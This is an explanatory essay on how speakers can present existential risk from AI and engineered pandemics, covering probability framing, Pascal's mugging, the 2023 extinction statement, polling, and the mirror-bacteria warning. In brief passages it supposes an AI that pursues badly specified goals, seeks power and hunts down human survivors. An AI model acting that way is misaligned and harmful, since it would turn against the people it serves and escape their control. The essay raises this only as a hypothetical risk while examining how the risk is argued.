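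A speaker can make the plane comparison using only Nanda's minimum, without relying on the survey for a claim about what half of researchers believe. Airlines operate something like 100,000 flights a day, so a 1% crash rate would bring down about a thousand planes a day, and hardly anyone would board at those odds.

### How the wording changes the felt risk

The same risk can feel larger or smaller depending on how a speaker states it. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that the chance over 50 years of driving was about 1 in 100, which is almost identical to Nanda's risk. Only 10% of the first group said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39% of the second. This suggests that converting 1% over a lifetime into 1 in 5,000 a year would make the risk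 easier to compare with safety standards but less alarming.

Changing a percentage into a count of cases tends to have the opposite effect. In a study that Slovic published with John Monahan and Donald MacGregor in 2000, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The researchers thought that counts, unlike percentages, bring violent individuals to mind.

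It is less clear that "1 in 100" would do the same for extinction. There are no hundred Earths to picture, and a hurried listener might think the phrase means that one person in a hundred will die. Other experiments have found that people judge "1 in 12" to be larger than the same proportion written with bigger numbers, such as "10 in 120", though a later meta-analysis found a smaller effect than the early reports had.

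Describing the safe outcome lowers the perceived risk. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation. When the figures were given as survival rates, 18% of participants chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures were given as death rates. "99% safe" would probably reassure people in the same way. A speaker who objects to that phrase should admit that "a 1% chance that everyone dies" also influences people, by making the risk seem greater.

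These experiments all concern risks to patients or drivers, which people know something about. The answer formats in polls also change people's own estimates of extinction risk, but this doesn't show how they would react to someone else's estimate. Stating both a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of avoiding it at least doesn't steer readers toward one reaction.

### Is it Pascal's mugging?

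Listeners who know some philosophy may object that the argument is a case of Pascal's mugging. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem that name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet seems like a good bet. The trick needs three premises:

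1. More of a good thing is always proportionately better, without limit.
2. The worth of a gamble is its value multiplied by its probability, however small the probability.
3. The chance that the mugger is telling the truth is above zero, and it shrinks more slowly than the promised reward grows.

Nanda's argument doesn't use the opening premise, because Nanda counts only people alive today, and a speaker can't increase that number to persuade a hesitant listener.

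Many people who reject the premise about tiny probabilities would ignore any chance below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such a man does not normally worry about. Nanda's 1% is a hundred times higher, and his 0.1% for engineered pandemics is ten times higher. But any risk falls below a threshold if someone divides it into short enough periods. A 1% risk of extinction over 50 years, for example, is about 1 in 1.8 million on a given day. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to the whole period in which people can act.

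As for the remaining premise, the mugger has no evidence except his word, and he chooses the reward to suit his purpose. Nanda's reasons for 1% concern brains, badly specified goals and the usefulness of power, and don't depend on how many people would die. A suspicious listener might still notice that Nanda chose 1% because it was enough for his case, but his own estimate was much higher.

The objection has more force against the effect of a particular action. A programme that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.99% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is exactly Buffon's threshold, and one donor's contribution to it has a far smaller chance. But a single bridge inspection also almost certainly prevents nothing, and few people raise this objection to bridge inspection. They judge the inspection system as a whole. Judged the same way, efforts that could together halve a 1% risk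 have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing extinction. The comparison with bridges fails if nobody knows whether the efforts work.

A 1% risk is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging, but a speaker can easily turn the argument into one. This usually happens when a listener doubts the number and the speaker replies that AI would deserve attention even if the chance were tiny. Promoters of miracle cures and get-rich-quick schemes make the same appeal. People rarely have time to work out the probabilities, so many have learned to reject any argument of that form.

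Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) argues that a listener who can't refute a speaker may still be right not to act. In the post, Alexander wrote that he had never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly, and he called this reluctance "commendable". He had also heard of a man who adopted a fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's wager.

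People who defend AI safety online report that hostile readers often think the case rests entirely on a tiny chance of a huge loss, and see that as a dishonest trick. These reports are anecdotal and cover only people who leave comments. But the "even if" reply also misrepresents any speaker who believes the danger is substantial, which is why Soares rejects small-probability arguments altogether.

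### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise the framing for a different reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works here. Insurers extrapolate from similar past events, but there are none for human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as feelings expressed in numbers.

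A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can accurately estimate the risk of extinction, because such records are built on questions that resolve within months or years, and mostly on events that are not extremely rare. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell whether 0.1% or 1% was the better estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, chosen for past accuracy, gave 0.38%. Weeks of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

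Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can't reasonably reject, and that a contested guess is not such a reason. They still favour government measures, such as making AI companies more open about their work, that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out a fuller position. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They want governments to reduce that uncertainty through research and make society more resilient to many kinds of accident and attack. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would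 make society more fragile.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid assuming a probability. A government that lets companies build ever more capable systems has in effect judged the danger small enough to accept, even if no official has written down a number. This is right, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The estimate matters little for measures that are worth taking at any plausible level of risk. It matters most for expensive or restrictive measures, such as a long pause, where someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% and someone who thinks it is 10% should reach opposite conclusions.

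Some people who worry about AI would rather drop the number. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, the blogger Lovre reasons that AI will probably change life on Earth faster than anything before it, and that rapid change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things, so the result could be very bad for people. Lovre finds debate about exact probabilities "distracting at best" and recommends competent government, peace and a deeper understanding of the technology, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But without a number, the risk can't be compared with safety standards, and a listener who hears only that disaster is possible can't tell how much to sacrifice to avoid it.

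Safety engineers have long worked with numbers they don't fully trust. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. It therefore requires the manufacturer to provide more evidence and show convincingly that the failure won't happen in service. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. For a speaker who compares AI to an aircraft, this difference matters more than whether the risk is 1%, because under aviation's rule a company that can't show its system is safe can't put it into service. But the FAA can ask for such proof because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, and nobody yet knows what equivalent proof for an advanced AI system would look like.

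## Relying on expert warnings and comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war

A speaker who would rather not defend a number can cite the people who are worried and compare the risk to dangers that listeners already take seriously. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did both in a signed, one-sentence statement it published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The statement includes no probability, date or policy.

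### Why one sentence

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leaders from Meta signed.

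Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but few of them worked at the leading companies. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose he wanted a sentence that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message, and he worried that people would object to small details in a longer text.

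The statement is so short that signing it doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is or which policies they support. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign in good conscience, and so could a supporter and an opponent of a pause. A speaker can cite the signatures to show that serious people worry about extinction, but not to support Nanda's 1% or any particular law.

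The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a further aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Hendrycks said many people in AI expressed concern only in private, so even their colleagues thought there were just "a handful of doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. If he was right, experts' apparent calm, which makes newcomers doubt the claim, was partly misleading, and publishing the names was a direct way to correct that impression. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.

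### What the comparison adds

Hendrycks compared AI risk to pandemics to show the harm of preparing too late, since pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He compared it to nuclear war to show that governments can cooperate against a shared danger, and because he wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before building the bomb.

Listeners can learn from both comparisons how large the danger might be, but not how AI would kill anyone. People already know how nuclear weapons kill, and pandemics have a long historical record. Roose noted that researchers who warn about AI sometimes do not explain how the disaster would happen. The nuclear comparison also fits poorly because people use AI for everyday tasks such as writing letters, and nuclear weapons have no such uses.

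The choice of comparison also affects how hard the problem seems. When supporters discussed the announcement in *Statement on AI Extinction*, one asked about the ozone layer, which governments had protected. Another replied that this would make AI sound trivially easy to fix, because regulators had needed to change only a few hundred factories that already had a substitute. A third pointed out that the world neglects pandemics and nuclear war, so giving AI the same attention would not be very reassuring.

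They also argued about climate change, which the statement leaves out. Some thought the omission was wise because many potential signatories would not rank AI beside climate change, and because in the United States the comparison could anger both the left and the right. The comparison could also mislead, since climate change is gradual and involves far more actors. But leaving out a danger that many people consider urgent can suggest that it matters less.

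### How many people agreed

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its release. It recruited people online and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, politics and location. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, though most of them still supported the statement.

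The same people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, close to Nanda's minimum, and 13% said there was no chance at all. In daily life, 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

Respondents could therefore agree without having to choose between AI and other priorities, or accept a tax, a law or a slower product. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree may not support specific policies, and that some who disagree may support action anyway. The poll also had no comparison group that saw the statement without the word "extinction" or without the mention of nuclear war, so it can't show whether either one raised agreement.

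An Australian survey in early 2024 found more agreement, with 80% of respondents wanting the prevention of "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*). Another account of the survey uses the word "extinction" for the same result, so a speaker who quotes the 80% should check which wording respondents saw.

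More recent American figures come from differently worded questions. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 US adults to rate their agreement with several positions on AI from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The position that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, almost the same as in 2024. Speeding up AI development to gain its benefits averaged −0.3. People who worried about severe dangers also tended to worry about biased algorithms and privacy, so most of the public did not see these as rival concerns.

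Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. This gap matters for a statement about priorities because people can readily agree that AI should be *a* priority while ranking many other things above it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that AI policy needs.

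### Why some people disagreed

A second study, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 US adults and asked them to explain their answers. It sorted the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes. An explanation could fit several themes or none.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
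| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

The statement's wording may have prompted many of the answers about other priorities, because it named pandemics and nuclear war and made a claim about priority. Many people compared AI with those risks. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and others thought the comparison extreme or unfair. An earlier poll helps explain the reaction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The statement therefore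 put AI, which few people chose, beside the danger they chose most often. However, respondents could choose only one cause, so the poll doesn't measure how dangerous they thought AI was in absolute terms.

People also understood "alongside" differently. Some objected because they took it to mean that AI was as important as nuclear war. Others could have taken it to mean that AI belongs in the same broad class of risks, or simply that governments should include it in their plans. Someone who rejects the strongest reading might accept the weakest, so Rethink Priorities suggested that some of the people who objected might still support action on AI.

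The comparison can't explain every answer about priorities. Climate change came up especially often, although the statement doesn't mention it. Dissenters aged 30 or under were more likely than older dissenters to say that other things mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%), and many of them had climate or social causes in mind. Adding climate change to the list might have satisfied them or given them another comparison to reject. The study didn't test this, because everyone saw the same sentence.

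Many who answered "not yet" apparently thought that if AI can't cause extinction today, no one needs to work on the problem now. One had written a paper about the danger in 1984 and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. For these listeners, pandemics may be a more useful comparison than nuclear war, because Hendrycks used COVID-19 to argue for preparing in advance. A speaker would still need to explain why preparation takes time. AI systems were much more capable by October 2026 than the ones these people had in mind, so the share who would say "not yet" today could be quite different.

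The figure for science fiction is surprisingly low, given how often defenders of the claim worry about sounding like a film, but the researchers counted only explicit mentions. People who called the danger "far-fetched" or a "fairy tale" may have had much the same reaction without mentioning science fiction.

Rethink Priorities was cautious about all these percentages. It didn't weight the answers to match the population, and the differences between age groups came from exploratory analysis of a small sample. People often don't know why they believe something and may invent a reason when asked, so addressing that reason might not change their minds. The dissenters were also a minority, and those who said other priorities mattered more made up about 11% of the whole sample. A speaker who dropped the comparison to please them could lose some of the people who agreed because of it. Only an experiment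 with different versions of the sentence could show which group is larger.

### Warnings since 2023

Later letters have asked for more. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Nanda, published an open letter that listed human extinction among AI's possible dangers. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and asked for the right to raise concerns without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

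In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. Its signatories called for a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Institute also published a poll in which 64% of US adults wanted superhuman AI held back until it is proven safe, or never developed.

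This statement relies more on a broad coalition than on technical expertise. Prince Harry's signature is no evidence of whether AI can kill everyone, but it may show some listeners that people outside technology share the concern. The statement makes a demand instead of a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war like the one in the 2023 statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

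AI company employees published another open letter in July 2026, and several chief executives spoke publicly in September. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). A speaker can now cite executives who support specific steps, which the 2023 sentence did not propose.

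But experts still disagree. In *Existential Risk?*, published a week after the 2023 statement, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that he respected scientists who had signed it, but that he didn't understand how AI could cause extinction. A listener who hears only the names of worried experts may feel misled after learning that other eminent experts disagree. When researchers later tested arguments on the public, the appeal to expert opinion did poorly.

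### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

Executives who warn that their own products could end humanity arouse suspicion, and critics have suggested several motives, including advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recounts the columnist Brian Merchant's argument that apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy" for someone in Altman's position. A product that might destroy the world must be powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Meyer added that the statement's vagueness suited the executives because it made the technology sound impressive without limiting what they could do. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also suggested that the warning was hype.

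Another possible motive is influence over regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had asked for rules before, and so gained a say in writing them. A newspaper column that supporters of the statement discussed argued that a large company can afford to comply with strict rules, but the cost can put a new competitor out of business. Altman had backed government licences for makers of the largest models.

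Critics also see the warnings as a distraction. The linguist Emily Bender wanted people to worry about the harm that companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and in his press release he called for action on harms that people already suffer.

Defenders of the statement reply that most signatories were academics, who had no AI company to promote. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had reason not to sign, since concern about AI might draw attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time. Self-interest also doesn't explain why Meta's leaders, who were selling AI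 too, didn't sign. Executives who deny the danger have an obvious interest in doing so.

The reply is a strong argument against the claim that the warnings are *only* marketing, but it doesn't make every signature equally good evidence. A warning should change a listener's mind only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if the danger were not real. Suppose a listener starts with an estimate of 1% and thinks an executive would issue the same warning either way. The executive's warning should then leave the estimate at 1%. If the listener thinks an independent scientist is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, that scientist's warning should raise the estimate to about 3%.

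A second scientist's warning adds less evidence than the first if both rely on the same argument. Many signatories had read the same work, and the statement passed from a few prominent researchers to staff at the AI companies. Hundreds of names are therefore much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate investigations would be. Signatories who are independent of the industry may not be completely neutral either. One commenter pointed out that professors can sign a warning about extinction and then change nothing about the harms they contribute to.

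Warnings deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up money to leave. David Krueger, an AI researcher and former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute before leaving it in early 2024. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. People who leave may gain attention or a new career from their warnings, and the most worried employees are the most likely to go. Their departures therefore show that some insiders sincerely believe in the danger, but not how many do.

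By this standard the executives' record is mixed. Signing the 2023 statement committed them to nothing. The 2025 statement would have required them to stop pursuing a goal that some of their companies openly hold, and they didn't sign it. Letting outside evaluators into their companies, as Amodei and Altman promised in 2026, is a real sacrifice if the evaluators can publish what they find. Slowing down is a much larger one, and Amodei sought to coordinate it with competitors. That is consistent with self-interest, but also with a sincere belief that stopping alone would only let someone else take the lead.

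A speaker facing a suspicious audience would therefore do better to cite Hinton, Bengio or a former employee than Altman. The experts need not be famous. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports estimates of AI's catastrophic risks, though not of extinction, by 272 specialists from industry, academia, government and the community. Executives are more useful for the narrower argument that someone outside the company should check its work. If a chief executive says his company's technology could kill everyone, critics have a reason to want that check whether they believe him or think he is lying.

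## Presenting the risk from engineered pandemics

Nearly every adult has lived through a pandemic, so a speaker who warns of a worse one can draw on listeners' memories. This makes Nanda's claim of at least a 0.1% extinction risk from biology much more persuasive. In 2022 he hoped it would seem "a lot more reasonable now than it did in 2019".

### From COVID-19 to an engineered pathogen

Nanda starts with COVID-19, which he calls one of the worst global disasters of his lifetime, though nowhere near an existential risk. He puts the death toll at the time of writing at 15 million, and thinks the world prepared badly and bungled much of its response.

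Next he imagines a deadlier natural pandemic. COVID-19 could have killed 30% of the people it infected, as smallpox did, or been most lethal to healthy young adults, as the 1918 influenza was. A listener doesn't have to believe in any new technology to see that things could have gone much worse.

Nanda brings in engineering only after this. Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, often to help predict or prevent outbreaks. He adds that not every company that makes DNA to order would refuse a dangerous request. He finds it highly plausible that someone will eventually create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic far worse than any natural one, and that an accident, a terrorist or a war will release it. He takes no side on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, because his argument needs only that it plausibly could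 have.

A listener can stop at any of these points and still conclude that governments should prepare better for pandemics.

### From mass death to extinction

The sequence makes the imagined pandemic much worse without bringing it close to extinction. A disease that infected everyone and killed 30% of them would leave about 5.8 billion survivors. Nanda admits it is "unclear" whether even an engineered pathogen could kill everyone. He thinks a sufficiently frightening one, released widely enough, plausibly could, and that a pandemic that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction.

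That last step is the weakest. An infectious disease generally has to pass from host to host, which becomes harder when the remaining people are few and far apart. The 83 million survivors would then have to die out for other reasons, such as failed harvests or fighting. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance of such a pandemic within a lifetime. To reach Nanda's 0.1%, the listener must also think the survivors have a one-in-ten chance of dying out. If the listener thinks that chance is one in a thousand, the risk of extinction falls to 0.001%, a hundredth of Nanda's minimum.

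Nanda says he finds it easier to see how AI could cause extinction than how an engineered pandemic could. He doesn't explain why, but a possible reason follows from his argument about power-seeking. Unlike a virus, which can't plan, a capable system that treated people as obstacles could search for survivors and respond to their defences.

### Extinction, collapse or something worse than COVID-19

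A speaker can avoid the weak step by claiming less.

| Wording | What the listener must accept | Deaths among 8.3 billion people | Policies it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The disease reaches everyone, or the survivors die out | 8.3 billion | Bans on creating particular organisms; refuges for small groups |
| Collapse of civilisation | Mass death stops food, power and government from recovering for a long time | No agreed number, but probably billions | Protected food, water and power supplies |
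| A pandemic worse than COVID-19 | Something recent could happen again on a larger scale | More than 15 million | Outbreak monitoring, vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories |

A pandemic worse than COVID-19 is at least as probable as one that ends civilisation or kills everyone, because the broader category includes both. If we count only people alive today, it may also involve more expected deaths. A 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.3 million expected deaths. A pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19 would kill 150 million people, so a 5.5% chance of one over a lifetime gives about the same number. Listeners who remember COVID-19 may well accept that 5.5% more readily than any figure for extinction. Since Nanda's argument leaves out future generations, he has little reason to insist on the word "extinction" here.

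Whether a speaker mentions extinction matters more for policy. Better vaccines and outbreak monitoring are useful against ordinary pandemics, so a speaker can argue for them without mentioning extinction. Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive make little sense to anyone who doesn't take extinction seriously. A permanent ban on a line of research is also easier to defend if the worst outcome is irreversible.

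Speakers may also lose less support for using stronger wording about engineered pandemics than about AI, if the Rethink Priorities pilot on controversial descriptions is a guide.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about the danger of mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" parts and their DNA from "right-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that if somebody made one, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to stop it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail as well.

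This scenario avoids the weak step in Nanda's argument, because a bacterium that could live in the wider environment would not need to spread from person to person, so isolation would protect survivors much less. In the worst case that Adamala and colleagues described, it would also kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including some that people need for food.

#### Who gave the warning

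Two members of the group wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that it included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), the science writer Stephen Ornes describes how they changed their minds. At a 2019 workshop for the US National Science Foundation, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a promising idea to fund. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells. No immunologist attended. Kate Adamala, later first author on the group's article, shared the initial grant.

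Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was studying the dangers of mirror cells with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, hoping the same, consulted leading ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

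Scientists who argue against their own research goals are more credible than executives who warn about products they continue to sell. But the scientists are not wholly independent of the people who make Nanda's claims. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, follows the ideas of effective altruism and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the scientists' group co-founded. The worry is older than effective altruism, though. Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised it in 1992, and hardly anyone pursued it.

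#### How they put it

The article gives no probability of disaster and doesn't use the word "extinction". Its authors wrote that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and disclosed that most of them had started out sceptical. They also said mirror life was probably at least a decade away. In The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, two co-authors repeated that the threat was not imminent.

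The Independent dropped some of this caution almost at once. It ran Sankaran's (2024) story under the headline *Lab-made ‘mirror bacteria’ could endanger all life on earth, scientists warn*, changing "a substantial fraction" of species to all of them. Some authors have also been less restrained in conversation. Esvelt told Ornes that "the entire future of humanity integrated over time" was at stake, the sort of argument Nanda advises speakers to postpone.

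"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and it asked funders to refuse such projects. It also proposed controls on a few of the steps towards a mirror cell. It asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting medicines.

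#### How others responded

Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created without convincing evidence of safety. Later that year, the two members writing for Think Global Health said they knew of no scientist who still had creating mirror life as a long-term goal. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, so the restraint may not be universal.

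Official bodies followed in 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used a six-word footnote to bar federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting in late September. Its organisers wrote in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that no binding global ban exists and that many restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

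The most prominent dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror-image molecules. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepted that nobody should create dangerous organisms but thought it premature to restrict basic research. His group took nearly four years to make one large fragment of mirror-image protein, and a living cell contains hundreds or thousands of kinds of component. He suggested waiting to regulate until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, which he thinks would still leave enough time. Kalra and colleagues reject this approach because they expect few reliable early warnings and think it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. This suggests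 that Zhu's checkpoint may not be far off, although the cell was neither mirror life nor fully alive.

Others question the danger itself. Some carbohydrates exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both, so a mirror bacterium might be easier to detect than its molecules suggest. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* summarises a press report of a study which found that mirror microbes would struggle to feed in nature. Critics replied that the study might underestimate the risk. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, ranked mirror life "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted research and discussion to continue. Settling the question by direct experiment would require making the organism.

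Institutions responded quickly to the warning about mirror bacteria, partly because they had little to give up. Mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses that scientists couldn't achieve in other ways, so even a small probability of disaster can justify not making them. Restricting AI would mean giving up much larger benefits, so a speaker can't expect "we cannot rule it out" to persuade people as easily. The response also came mainly from scientists, funders and officials, so it is weak evidence of how the public would react.

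### Detail that convinces and detail that helps an attacker

Specialists will challenge a vague warning about an engineered virus, as Eric Xing did with his comparison to Lego. But a speaker who answered him fully might tell a would-be attacker how to make one. A responsible expert may therefore have to withhold the most convincing answer in public, and listeners can't easily tell whether the expert is withholding an answer or doesn't have one.

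Supporters of the mirror life warning thought publicity was worth the risk. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from December 2024, argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". Kalra and colleagues call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills are spread around the world and hidden research would make rival governments suspicious. Both arguments depend partly on timing. No attacker can make a mirror bacterium today, so the scientists could explain the danger years before the explanation could help an attacker. If a competent laboratory could already make a pathogen, publicizing the danger would leave less time to respond and could do harm immediately.

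A speaker can be specific about safeguards without describing any pathogen, for example by explaining that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders, or that laboratory accidents happen even at high-security sites. Listeners then learn what a government could fix, but they still have to decide whose judgement to trust about how bad the worst case would be.

### What people remember about COVID-19

COVID-19 made pandemics vivid, but it also left people bitterly divided over lockdowns, vaccines and the origin of the virus. A speaker who mentions COVID-19 may restart those arguments before getting to engineered pathogens.

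The same memory can also support opposite policies. Someone who suspects a laboratory leak may want to stop risky research, while someone who credits laboratories with the vaccines may want to expand it. The July 2026 policy that covers mirror organisms also ends federal funding for other "dangerous" gain-of-function work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Both sides say they want to protect people from pandemics, so convincing listeners that pandemics are terrible doesn't tell them which policy to support.

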